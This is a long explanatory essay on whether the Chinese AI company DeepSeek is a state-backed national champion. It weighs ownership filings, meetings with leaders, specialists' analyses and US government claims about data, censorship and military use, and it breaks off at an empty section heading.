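# Is DeepSeek a national champion? How China specialists and their critics judge its ties to the Chinese state

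## What a national champion is, and where DeepSeek came from

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, in the eastern province of Zhejiang. It develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and publishes most of them with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models. Liang Wenfeng, who had made a fortune in computer-driven share trading, founded the company in July 2023 with money from a hedge fund. Few people outside the industry had heard of it until January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American systems at what looked like a fraction of the cost, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a single day.

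Within a month Liang had met both China's premier and its president, and people abroad had begun arguing about what sort of company DeepSeek was. Some American politicians and commentators describe it as an instrument of the Chinese Communist Party. Many specialists on Chinese technology saw a private outsider that the state had noticed late. Both sides use the term "national champion", usually without defining it.

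The specialists work largely from Chinese-language material. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, follows Chinese AI policy through official documents and conversations with people close to the drafting. ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast, draws on Chinese media, official readouts and interviews, and some of its contributors write under pseudonyms. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, tracks policy papers, research and company statements. Being in China brings it closer to its subject but also puts it under the same authorities as the companies it follows. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) relies more on data. Its *China’s Artificial Intelligence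 Industry Alliance* uses the websites, press coverage and commercial database entries of hundreds of member organisations. Researchers can reconstruct shareholdings, policies and speeches from such material, but they cannot use it to detect a private phone call from an official.

### Four meanings of one label

A national champion is a company that a government selects and supports so that it leads an industry at home and competes for the country abroad. Its owners may be private. People who apply the term to DeepSeek may mean any of four things: that the state created the company or funded its start; that an official body has named it a champion; that the state supports it with money, chips, data or contracts that rivals do not get; or that the state can control what it does. A company can have one of these without the others. For example, the state can name a firm it does not own, or subsidise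 one whose research it does not direct.

Journalists seldom say which they mean. In May 2026 TNW's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* described the company as moving from self-funded outlier to "state-backed national champion". It cited reports that the Big Fund, the state's main investor in the chip industry, was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first outside fundraising. The article acknowledged that the deal had not closed. When it did, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) listed one state investor, the national AI fund, which contributed 1 billion of the more than 50 billion yuan raised.

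Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, wrote that DeepSeek already had the government's money a month before those reports of completion. Lazarus reserved the term "national champions" for other companies, writing that the Chinese government had identified the model developers Moonshot AI and StepFun and the chip designer Moore Threads as such. None of the three was on China's official list of AI leaders at the end of 2024.

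The phrase "national treasure" similarly began as reporters' own description of DeepSeek's standing and was later presented as a government label. In March 2025 two reporters at The Information, an American technology news site, wrote that DeepSeek had earned "a status akin to national treasure". Firstpost, an Indian outlet that drew on their story, then told its readers that Xi Jinping's administration had "labelled" DeepSeek a national treasure.

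### Lenovo and Huawei

The question of how state favour affects a technology company predates DeepSeek. In early 2025, Code Smith, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor, asked in *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek’s New Burdens* what DeepSeek would gain and lose from being treated as a national champion, and drew two precedents from books on Chinese industry.

Douglas Fuller's *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* describes how the computer maker Lenovo innovated fast in its first years and then grew close to the state. In 1996 it won a large national tender for information technology, and direct state purchases rose from 21 to 31 percent of its sales. Fuller argues that because Lenovo could count on sales to the state, it had little reason to pay for developing new technology, and it let its early inventiveness lapse without anyone having to order it to.

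Huawei developed differently. In 1994 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, met Jiang Zemin, then China's president. Eva Dou's *House of Huawei* treats the meeting as a turning point, after which the government gradually reversed policies that had favoured foreign makers of telephone switches. Ren still feared nationalisation, and one official warned him that state ownership would kill the company. When aides to the vice-premier Zhu Rongji offered more loans after a visit in 1996, Ren declined. Huawei committed at least a tenth of its revenue to research. By 2002 it was investing in third-generation mobile equipment, although the state kept delaying the networks that would use it. That work cost 6 billion yuan and caused Huawei's first loss, and with no market at home the company had to sell abroad. Fuller judges that the investment paid off.

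Two companies picked for their contrast are too few to establish a rule, but they help distinguish state support from state control. Huawei accepted favourable policy while refusing loans that might have given the state a claim on it. Its closeness to the government still caused it serious trouble abroad later. Code Smith expected similar trade-offs for DeepSeek, with easier funding and contracts but also political study sessions, official suspicion of Liang's background in finance, and perhaps pressure to stop publishing weights. The article said all this was speculation, called the evidence of state involvement at that point "flimsy", and named four signs that would change that assessment.

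### The national AI team

China does have an official list. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies to build "open innovation platforms" for AI: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Meng and Dai, in *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*, called the four the government's first batch of national champions in AI. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision. Ten more followed in August 2019: Yitu, Mininglamp, Huawei, Ping An, Hikvision, JD.com, Megvii, Qihoo 360, TAL Education and Xiaomi.

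According to DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019), companies apply for membership, and the ministry assembles a panel of experts to assess them. Members open their tools and data to smaller firms and report on their progress every year. In return, they get official endorsement and access to parts of the public sector. Tencent got access to medical data, iFlytek to the courts, and SenseTime to surveillance systems.

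*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, by the legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025), lists fifteen members as of December 2024, and DeepSeek is not among them. DeepSeek evidently rose without the title, but its absence does not show that the ministry would have refused it one. The latest additions in the table date from 2019, four years before DeepSeek existed, and the ministry drew up its fields before the boom in language models.

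### How the party-state reaches firms it does not own

The state holds little equity even in the national team. Cheng and Lim put its average stake across the fifteen companies at 6.17 percent, and their table shows no state equity in ten of them. Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, had the largest state holding at 41.6 percent. Cheng and Lim explain how the party-state (the Party and the government it directs) influences such companies by looking at its roles as investor, regulator and customer.

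The state can gain considerable influence from a minority stake. A subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile agreed to buy 15 percent of iFlytek, later about 12 percent, and the shares came with a seat on the board and another on a committee that advises on strategy. A golden share is smaller still, often about 1 percent, but carries special rights such as a veto over investment plans or senior appointments. A fund under China's internet regulator has taken golden shares in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. The state can also invest through several layers of funds. WireScreen, a data company that traces Chinese corporate filings, followed the funds behind Moonshot AI in *Built and Owned* (2026) and found that eighteen government bodies indirectly held a combined 18.1 percent of its Beijing company.

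Local governments rely heavily on money to regulate companies, according to Cheng and Lim. These governments subsidize companies that follow national goals and enforce rules lightly in new fields, and the companies have some say in the rules. Procurement can be more powerful than these tools, and Code Smith attributes Hikvision's rise largely to state purchases. But Cheng and Lim found that contracts and regulations tightly restrict what suppliers may do with government data, so a contract does not automatically bring a company a trove of it.

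Other channels involve no money. Founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have held seats in national political bodies. China's Company Law requires companies to accommodate Party organisations, and the Party's constitution calls for a cell wherever three or more members work. Some cells do little more than hold study meetings, while others have a say in management. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and security services technical help.

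These legal duties bind every company in China, so they cannot show that Beijing has singled out DeepSeek, though they do give foreign governments good reason to worry about their citizens' data. Investment, contracts and access to chips are better evidence because they differ from firm to firm. But investment is weaker evidence than it used to be. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook that Lazarus reports.

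### High-Flyer and the founding of DeepSeek

The record of DeepSeek's origins is fairly clear. Liang was born in 1985 in a village in Guangdong, the son of two primary school teachers, and studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University. In the mid-2010s he co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which uses computer models to choose trades. By 2021 it managed 100 billion yuan, about $13.8 billion, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*. Liang was by then buying Nvidia chips in the thousands, and he later said that High-Flyer had acquired 10,000 A100s before American export controls cut off the supply. In April 2023 the fund announced a laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most mental tasks), and on 17 July it became a separate company, DeepSeek.

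In a July 2024 interview summarised in Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Liang argued that capital was not the problem for Chinese companies, which instead lacked confidence and the ability to organise talent. He did not sound like a founder looking for a patron. The Jamestown Foundation notes that DeepSeek's presence in Beijing set off online speculation about state support. An office there is weak evidence of such support, because much of the industry works in the city.

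Exovera (2025), a research firm, found that in January 2025 a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held 99 percent of DeepSeek and Liang held 1 percent. Liang also held most of the partnership, and Barboza (2025), in *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies*, put his total stake at 84 percent, with colleagues from High-Flyer also holding shares. Barboza, who runs WireScreen and so has a database to sell, concluded that DeepSeek was built "officially, with private and not state capital". The word "officially" matters because filings record who owns shares, not whether a company has received favours. Still, nothing in the filings points to a state founder, and WireScreen reached the same result in August 2026 for all five of the independent Chinese model developers it examined.

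Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies that tried to invest, but Liang was still refusing outside investment in March 2025, according to GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* reports that in April 2026 he put in more of his own money, which raised his direct holding from 1 to 34 percent and left his effective stake at 84.3 percent. Outside investors came in only after that, first in the June round and then in a $15 billion round. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) describes the second round as backed by Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

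### Two meetings in early 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, Premier Li Qiang held a symposium in Beijing. Its purpose was to collect opinions on the report that the premier delivers to the legislature each March, according to Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025). Liang was one of nine guests. The others included a robotics executive, a banker, an Olympic gymnast and the director of a centre for ancient books, according to Bitwise's *China AI Policy Updates* for ChinaTalk. The official readout gave almost no detail of the discussion.

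Bitwise read the invitation as political recognition of DeepSeek's place in Chinese AI, and expected it to bring burdens such as golden shares. Writing for Reuters, Baptista (2025) more cautiously called Liang's presence a potential sign that DeepSeek's success mattered to Beijing's hopes of overcoming export controls. The invitation gave Liang standing, but other AI executives have received similar ones. Robin Li of Baidu had attended a similar event a year earlier. In January 2026 the head of MiniMax, another model developer, was a guest, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

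Scanlon (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, takes the meeting as proof that China sees the company as "a champion of its technological ambitions", but dates it to early 2024, a year too early. The mistake affects the argument. In early 2024 DeepSeek was a little-known laboratory a few months old, so a meeting between the premier and Liang, its founder, would have looked like state sponsorship before the company had succeeded. By January 2025, when the meeting took place, DeepSeek had released several well-regarded models. Officials must still have chosen Liang before R1 made him famous, so they were not simply reacting to foreign headlines.

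The second meeting was grander. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping received the heads of leading private companies in the Great Hall of the People, and Liang sat among much more established figures, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Jack Ma of Alibaba. Xi was addressing private business as a whole, after years in which regulators had treated technology companies harshly. Ren had a comparable audience in 1994, but Huawei's fortunes changed because of the policy that followed, not the meeting itself. Liang did not become a public face for Chinese AI. In April 2026 Digital Today, a Korean outlet citing the South China Morning Post, reported that he had rarely appeared in public since the televised meeting with Xi.

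## The specialists' case that DeepSeek began as a private outsider

Most of the specialists formed their first view of DeepSeek within a few weeks of R1's release, and they relied on the same few facts. They knew who had funded the company, roughly who worked there, and that its founder had met the premier. They agreed that the state had not built DeepSeek but disagreed about what the state would do next. ChinaTalk changed its account in 2026.

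### Code Smith's four signs

In early 2025 Code Smith asked whether DeepSeek needed Beijing at all, or would do better if Beijing stayed out of the way. State support could bring considerable gains. Political backing makes an investment in China safer, so official approval could help DeepSeek raise private money at a better valuation even if the state paid nothing. The state also had money to offer, including a new 60 billion yuan government fund for AI and a 1 trillion yuan financing programme at the Bank of China. Local governments run large computing centres and had begun to give small firms vouchers for computing time. Officials hold health, traffic and industrial data that a private lab cannot easily get, and Code Smith thought they might even help DeepSeek get round export controls.

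DeepSeek's fame also created risks. High-Flyer had published a complaint that the state blamed it for market swings in 2024, and officials might pay more attention to such complaints once Liang became a symbol of Chinese innovation. Italy was already investigating how DeepSeek handled personal data, and visible state support would give other governments a reason to ban the app.

One meeting with the premier proved little, so Code Smith told readers to watch for four signs of deeper state involvement: golden shares or state representatives on the board; direct funding, such as from government AI funds; preferential access to computing power or data; and major government contracts. Money, computing power and contracts would help DeepSeek without necessarily giving the state a say in its decisions.

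This list is useful because outsiders can check much of it in company filings and tender notices, but it has gaps. If an official's praise brings in private investors, the filings will show only private investment. Government offices can download DeepSeek's open weights and run them without paying the company, so heavy official use may produce no contract. The list also omits restrictions on staff, which were among the first forms of state attention reported in 2025.

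Code Smith left open whether Liang could refuse if the state wanted to make DeepSeek a national champion. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had refused state loans, but that was before Huawei was famous abroad.

### Xu and Schneider on a lab that did not need the state

Kevin Xu, a technology investor who had worked at GitHub and in Barack Obama's press office, gave the fullest early explanation of how DeepSeek could have arisen without state help. Jordan Schneider interviewed him for ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* shortly after the market shock of January 2025. Xu thought the company resembled a university laboratory more than a business, because High-Flyer funded it and nobody had sales targets to meet. The fund had probably run its own data centre since 2019, so its engineers had long practice in getting the most out of their chips. Liang had also looked for venture capital and found none, because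 Chinese investors were not interested in a lab with an idealistic goal and no product. Other Chinese labs had to answer to commercial or state-backed investors, or to a parent company that wanted returns.

Xu objected to fitting DeepSeek into a Chinese industrial strategy, and contrasted it with the chipmaker SMIC. SMIC was trying to reach a point its Taiwanese rival TSMC had already reached. It could hire an engineer who had done the work before, buy equipment and add state subsidies. Researchers at the frontier of AI do not know what will work, so experience and money help them less.

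Xu overstated the contrast, because R1 was partly an attempt to catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI had shown with its o1 model that a system could improve its answers by reasoning at length, and DeepSeek reproduced the result within months. Xu also explains only why a lab could succeed without subsidies. The ownership filings are better evidence that DeepSeek did.

Xu was more convincing on the timing of the releases. Xu thought the staff simply wanted to finish before the Lunar New Year holiday, though some people took R1's release on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration for a political message. DeepSeek had released V3, the model underneath R1, on the day after Christmas, and anyone seeking attention in the West would have avoided both dates.

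Xu also gave little weight to official praise. China's industry ministry had set a goal of two or three internationally recognised open-source projects by 2025, and Xu said DeepSeek would let officials report success "whether they had a role in it or not". This is a good reason to discount Beijing's later claims of credit. Xu had no idea what the meeting with Li Qiang would lead to, but expected DeepSeek to keep its structure for at least another year or two. DeepSeek took its first outside money about a year and a half later.

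Schneider doubted that the state had much to offer DeepSeek, which could get chips more easily from a large cloud company than from a city government's computing centre and had little need for tax breaks. He regarded party cells, golden shares and political study trips as annoyances. He worried more about restrictions on publishing model weights. If a model on a laptop could one day break into a hospital's computers, he expected the Party's leaders to limit what Chinese labs could publish, which they could do without owning any shares in the labs.

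### Sheehan's policy cycle

Matt Sheehan said in a Carnegie Endowment Q&A on 28 January that DeepSeek's success had endeared it to the Chinese government and would probably bring it far more resources (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025, *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*). He added that the same success could later harm the company, because Chinese leaders tend to control technology companies more tightly when they feel secure about the country's technology.

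In July, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) developed this idea into a history of four periods. It explains policy by how confident the leadership feels about Chinese AI and how well the economy is doing.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
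| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States, perhaps ahead | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021, after a pandemic slump | Antitrust cases, fines, new rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules, more weight on growth |
| From early 2025 | Confident again, after R1 | Weak, with falling venture investment | Unsettled, with early signs of tightening |

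The rules for generative AI show how the loosening worked. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published a draft that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and their models' output, which no developer could do. Scholars criticised it at roundtables and in print, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version came out in July with many of the changes they wanted, the same month DeepSeek became a separate company. DeepSeek grew without state money, as far as anyone can tell, but under rules the state had just relaxed to help companies like it.

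According to the cycle, the state will first favour a private lab that suddenly becomes famous, then control it. The Carnegie Endowment paper is more cautious about 2025, because the cycle's two causes pointed in opposite directions that year. Leaders had regained their confidence, which made control more likely. But venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year, and the government badly needed the growth that AI might bring.

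Singer and Sheehan describe this as the first such split since 2017, but their own first period does not fit that claim well. During that period, the economy was growing steadily, leaders still thought China was behind, and policy was loose. If that period counts as a split, confidence may matter more than growth, and a tightening after R1 is more likely than they allowed. Either way, four periods are very few to base a forecast on.

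State control over DeepSeek had become somewhat tighter by the time the specialists wrote. According to press reports cited in the Carnegie Endowment paper, officials in Zhejiang were screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's management and had told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees had reportedly surrendered their passports. The officials appear to have been protecting a company they had recently come to value. This fits the account of a private origin well, since a state that already ran DeepSeek would have had less need to set up such checks after R1. But the checks also made "outsider" a poor description of the company by mid-2025.

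MERICS (2025), a Berlin institute that studies China, found in July 2025 that AI models and applications benefited from a helpful environment but got less direct state support than the layers beneath them, such as chips. This supports one part of the specialists' case, because it suggests that a developer of language models was not an obvious candidate for large subsidies.

### How ChinaTalk's account changed in 2026

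By spring 2026, ChinaTalk was using the label that Code Smith had treated as a hypothesis. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, published after the model's release in April, describes DeepSeek as having become "China's national champion for LLMs" and argues that this held back its research. DeepSeek was expected, more than any other lab, to prove the worth of Chinese chips, while competitors used smuggled Nvidia chips or rented capacity abroad. ChinaTalk thinks DeepSeek lost money and staff because of this expectation, which probably also led to a failed training run in mid-2025 that delayed V4 by months. The company still trained V4 on Nvidia hardware.

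ChinaTalk's use of "national champion" is unusual because it describes a company that suffered from its symbolic position instead of benefiting from it. The article also names no official body that gave DeepSeek the title. Its account of the delay comes from the Chinese news site 36Kr, whose sources blamed both the move from Nvidia to Huawei chips and disagreements inside the company. None of the quoted sources said officials had ordered the move. A Chinese technology blogger whom ChinaTalk translates thought patriotism had little to do with the move, because computing power was scarce and any sensible lab would want its models to run on whatever chips it could buy.

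ChinaTalk also said it would be very surprised if the state put billions into open models, because Beijing cares more about hardware. The national AI fund's small share of the June round does little to contradict that forecast.

Minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked online in July 2026, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* examined them in August. Liang spoke of a "historic mission" when he discussed China's dependence on foreign chips, and he said DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a domestic hardware industry. ChinaTalk concluded that he had "somewhat settled into the national-champion role", though he did not want to be an open part of what it calls "China, Inc."

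Liang also told the investors that the government would not give the company a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, because the Party has far more power over a small lab than the remark suggests and Liang was trying to assure investors that he would be careful with their money. The patriotic passages need the same caution, since a founder raising money in China has reasons to sound useful to the country. Even if Liang meant every word, we cannot tell from the minutes whether he supports technological self-reliance out of belief or because he has no real choice. But in the July 2024 interview, well before officials courted him in public, he was already saying Chinese companies should contribute to basic innovation instead of living off other people's, so he seems to have come to at least part of this view on his own.

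### Ding's opinions and the texts he publishes

Readers can easily mistake Jeffrey Ding's translations for his opinions. In 2025 his ChinAI newsletter published an editorial from the *Beijing Cultural Review*, which Ding describes as an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals. The journal's editors contrasted American "monopolistic tech capital" with a humane, open-source approach led by DeepSeek. In *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, Marianne Lu, a RAND fellow who wrote the issue's analysis as a guest, explains that the editors believed DeepSeek and the socialist system behind it could help build a better model of AI for society. Ding himself thought the editorial made "some overly crude comparisons".

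The editorial praises DeepSeek for achieving so much with modest resources, which fits the account of it as a private outsider, but also gives the political system some of the credit. American critics of DeepSeek also tie it to the system, though with alarm rather than pride. Neither reaction is evidence about who ran the company.

Ding returned to DeepSeek after the release of V4, in issues titled "DeepSeek as Road Builder" in April 2026 and "DeepSeek's 'Huawei-like' Mission in AI" in May. The second title compares the companies' missions, not their ownership or funding. Because Huawei's history includes both technical ambition and state favour, the title should not be read as a finding of state backing.

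Ding's clearest statements on the Party's power over AI labs concern the whole industry. In May 2026, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding responded to a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Anthropic had assumed that if a Chinese lab had built something like its Mythos model, which can find and exploit software flaws, the Party would have had access first. Ding saw "some validity" in this, because Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities may require a lab to tell the government about the flaws it finds. But the rules are unclear about which organisations they cover and how serious a flaw must be before it must be reported, and Ding quotes a study that casts doubt on the industry ministry's ability to handle all the reports.

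Ding disagreed outright with Anthropic about military use. His research finds that China lags well behind the United States in efficiently sharing technology, facilities and personnel between civilian industry and the armed forces. He also rejects the idea that the two national systems are sealed off from each other, noting that the American company Perplexity offered a version of R1 retrained to remove its censorship. A legal right to demand something from DeepSeek may therefore be less useful in practice than it appears, and once DeepSeek has published a model's weights, neither the company nor Beijing can control every copy.

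Work by Concordia AI and CSET bears on the question only indirectly. Concordia works mainly on safety and governance, and CSET's study maps China's AI industry alliance, not DeepSeek's owners or its dealings with officials.

### The argument from private origin

The specialists base their shared inference that DeepSeek began as a private outsider on three facts: it was privately funded, it hired young researchers trained in China, and it attracted little official notice before 2025. The private funding is the strongest evidence because company filings support it.

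DeepSeek's hiring is weaker evidence that it began as a private outsider. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, drew on Chinese press reports that the company looked for people born around 1998 with no more than five years of work experience. They also translated notes from a closed meeting of Chinese researchers and investors, where participants said that most of the team had graduated from domestic universities. This sets DeepSeek apart from the chip industry, where state-backed firms hired veterans from Taiwan and South Korea. But a state laboratory could also hire young graduates, and public universities had trained many of DeepSeek's.

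Schneider and colleagues wrote that China's AI community had rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. That is probably a little too strong, since the company's low prices had already set off a price war among Chinese developers. The claim also concerns researchers and investors rather than officials, and some officials knew enough about Liang to put him on the premier's guest list.

Claims from friendly insiders also call for some caution. The participants in that closed meeting said DeepSeek took compliance seriously and had bought no chips in breach of export controls. In the minutes leaked in 2026, Liang reportedly told investors that the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He may have been describing a later period, but the participants had no obvious way to check their earlier assurances.

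The argument is weakest when readers use the company's origin to settle who controls it now. Alibaba and Tencent also began as private companies, and a state fund later took golden shares in their subsidiaries. The specialists mostly avoided this mistake. Code Smith listed signs to watch for because the situation could change, and Sheehan said he expected more control in the same interview in which he described DeepSeek's success. Their articles from January and February 2025 were never meant to describe the company in late 2026, though some people quote them that way.

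The specialists disagree about how state attention affects a company like DeepSeek. Code Smith saw a bargain that benefited both sides, while Schneider thought DeepSeek had little to gain. ChinaTalk later concluded that DeepSeek's symbolic role had already damaged its research. In Sheehan's view, the effect depends on timing, because the state provides resources first and imposes restrictions later.

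Ding's doubts raise a harder disagreement about how well the Chinese state can use its powers. Officials who cannot process large numbers of vulnerability reports may still be able to collect a few hundred passports. The state could therefore have strong influence over DeepSeek's staff and meetings but much less ability to direct its research.

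## The case that DeepSeek serves the Party

Most of the case that DeepSeek works for the Communist Party comes from three American statements in the first half of 2025. In OpenAI's March submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". In April the bipartisan House Select Committee on the CCP published a report on its investigation. The report's subtitle, given in the press release *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), calls the company the Party's "latest tool" for spying, stealing and subverting export controls. In June a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so (interview carried in NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military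 And Evaded Export Controls*).

The US government has since acted on these views. Congress restricted DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' systems in its 2026 defence act, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order became public only in October, Nagle reported in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Their chairmen compared the models to Huawei's network equipment and wrote that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

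People who say DeepSeek serves the Party may mean that it must obey the state, that the state uses its models, or that the state directs it. These claims need different evidence. A company must obey if it cannot lawfully refuse an official's demand, which is true of every company in China. Anyone can use a model with open weights, including an army that has never contacted the developer. The state would be directing DeepSeek if officials decided what it researches, releases or sells, and only this would make the company a "tool" as the House committee's subtitle uses the word. A government may reasonably rely on the duty to obey alone when it decides which software to allow in its offices.

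Two of the House committee's four main findings have little to do with these claims. The committee thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had copied the abilities of American models by harvesting their output, and said the company appeared to use restricted Nvidia chips. If both findings are right, DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms of service and perhaps American law, but a private company trying to build models quickly would have had the same reasons to do so.

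### User data and the duty to obey

DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms that the company sends users' data to China. According to the House committee, this includes users' chat histories, device details and how they type. The committee says four Chinese laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and national intelligence, compel companies to share data with the authorities. It does not examine what any of them requires, but its basic point is sound. DeepSeek would find it very hard to refuse a Chinese security agency that wanted an American user's chat history.

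The committee overstated its evidence on how the data travels. Researchers at Feroot Security had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that linked to China Mobile, a state-owned operator that American regulators barred from the US market in 2019. The committee admitted that nobody had confirmed how much data passed that way, but still called the website and app a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. It also suspected that the app's failure to encrypt much of the data it sent was deliberate. Careless engineering is more likely, because a state that can demand data from the company's servers does not need to intercept it on the way there.

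Some in the American government go further and say that the Chinese authorities already receive the data. The select committee said in a press release that DeepSeek covertly funnels it to the Party, but the committee's report shows only that the data goes to China. A State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that the company was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. Reuters published no documents to support the claim, and DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices. The American government may well have evidence it cannot publish, but outsiders cannot assess it.

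The best reply to the data argument is that it applies much less to DeepSeek's models than to its online service. Wiggers noted in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models* (2025) that OpenAI's submission blurred the distinction. By then, Microsoft and Amazon had added R1 to their own cloud services, according to GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat*. Customers who use it there need not send anything to Hangzhou.

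The Homeland Security order's stated concerns include the location of DeepSeek's servers and the possibility that Chinese authorities could reach sensitive American data, as ABC News reported in *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). Those are good reasons to keep the app off government computers. But the order also covers third-party products developed with DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), and some of those may never contact a Chinese server. Banning those products requires a different argument, such as OpenAI's warning that the Party could compel DeepSeek to alter a model so that it causes harm, though OpenAI cited no case of this happening. Such a change would stay in the weights after someone downloaded them, and ordinary evaluations may miss it, according to the November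 report.

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far. In the remarks ABC News reported, the spokesperson did not say whether the authorities could obtain the data.

### Censored answers

The evidence for censorship is stronger because anyone can test it. The House committee reported that the chatbot alters or suppresses its answers to 85 percent of questions on topics that are politically sensitive for the Party, such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. The figure comes from the software-testing company Promptfoo. A filter in the app deletes some answers before the user can read them, and training has slanted the model itself. People who download the weights avoid the filter, but the slant remains unless they retrain the model, as Perplexity did.

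China's 2023 rules on generative AI services, which companies and scholars had persuaded the regulator to soften, require output to reflect "core socialist values". The rules also apply to DeepSeek's domestic rivals, so a company free of any state direction would give much the same answers if it wanted to stay in business in China. The committee came close to saying so when it described compliance with state ideology as a condition of survival there, but it also called DeepSeek a system "designed to serve the CCP", as if obedience were the company's purpose. The difference may hardly matter to an American student asking about Taiwan, who reads the Party's line either way.

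### Use by the military

According to the State Department official, DeepSeek appears more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and related defence organisations. Reuters could not verify the number. Even if it is correct, it does not show whether DeepSeek won any contracts. A buyer can name DeepSeek in a tender because it wants a server able to run DeepSeek's models, in which case the money goes to the server's maker.

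The November 2026 report describes a notice, dated 10 July, that specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where soldiers practise on computer systems, and called for the model to support "intelligent attack" (IANS, *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills*, 2026). For a command system, the military wanted servers able to handle Alibaba's Qwen as well as DeepSeek. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, according to IANS. The notices are still good evidence that the PLA wants these models.

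The same investigation reported something closer to a working relationship between the military and Zhipu, another model developer. People associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company. The report's published annexes include one on Zhipu and the PLA's cyber force but none on DeepSeek's dealings with the military. There is also a classified annex, so we cannot conclude that investigators found nothing on those dealings.

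John Moolenaar, the select committee's chairman, made a related charge in a January 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, writing that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, 2026). If working on a model that an army later adopts counts as serving that army, then by Moolenaar's account Nvidia served it too. Criminals also use DeepSeek's models. The November report says that whoever breached several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool that ran on one.

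The State Department official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, the official's only claim that open weights cannot explain. If that is true, DeepSeek chose, or at least agreed, to work for the military. But supplying an army does not put a company under state direction. OpenAI could hardly argue otherwise, since in its own submission it asked Washington to create "glide paths" for American AI companies to win government contracts, including for national security projects.

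Nine Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, according to Han's *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to China military-linked firms*. The June 2026 edition of the list has 188 names. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026) names Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD first among the additions. The Pentagon probably did not add DeepSeek, since a newspaper would likely have named it alongside them.

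### Research links and local subsidies

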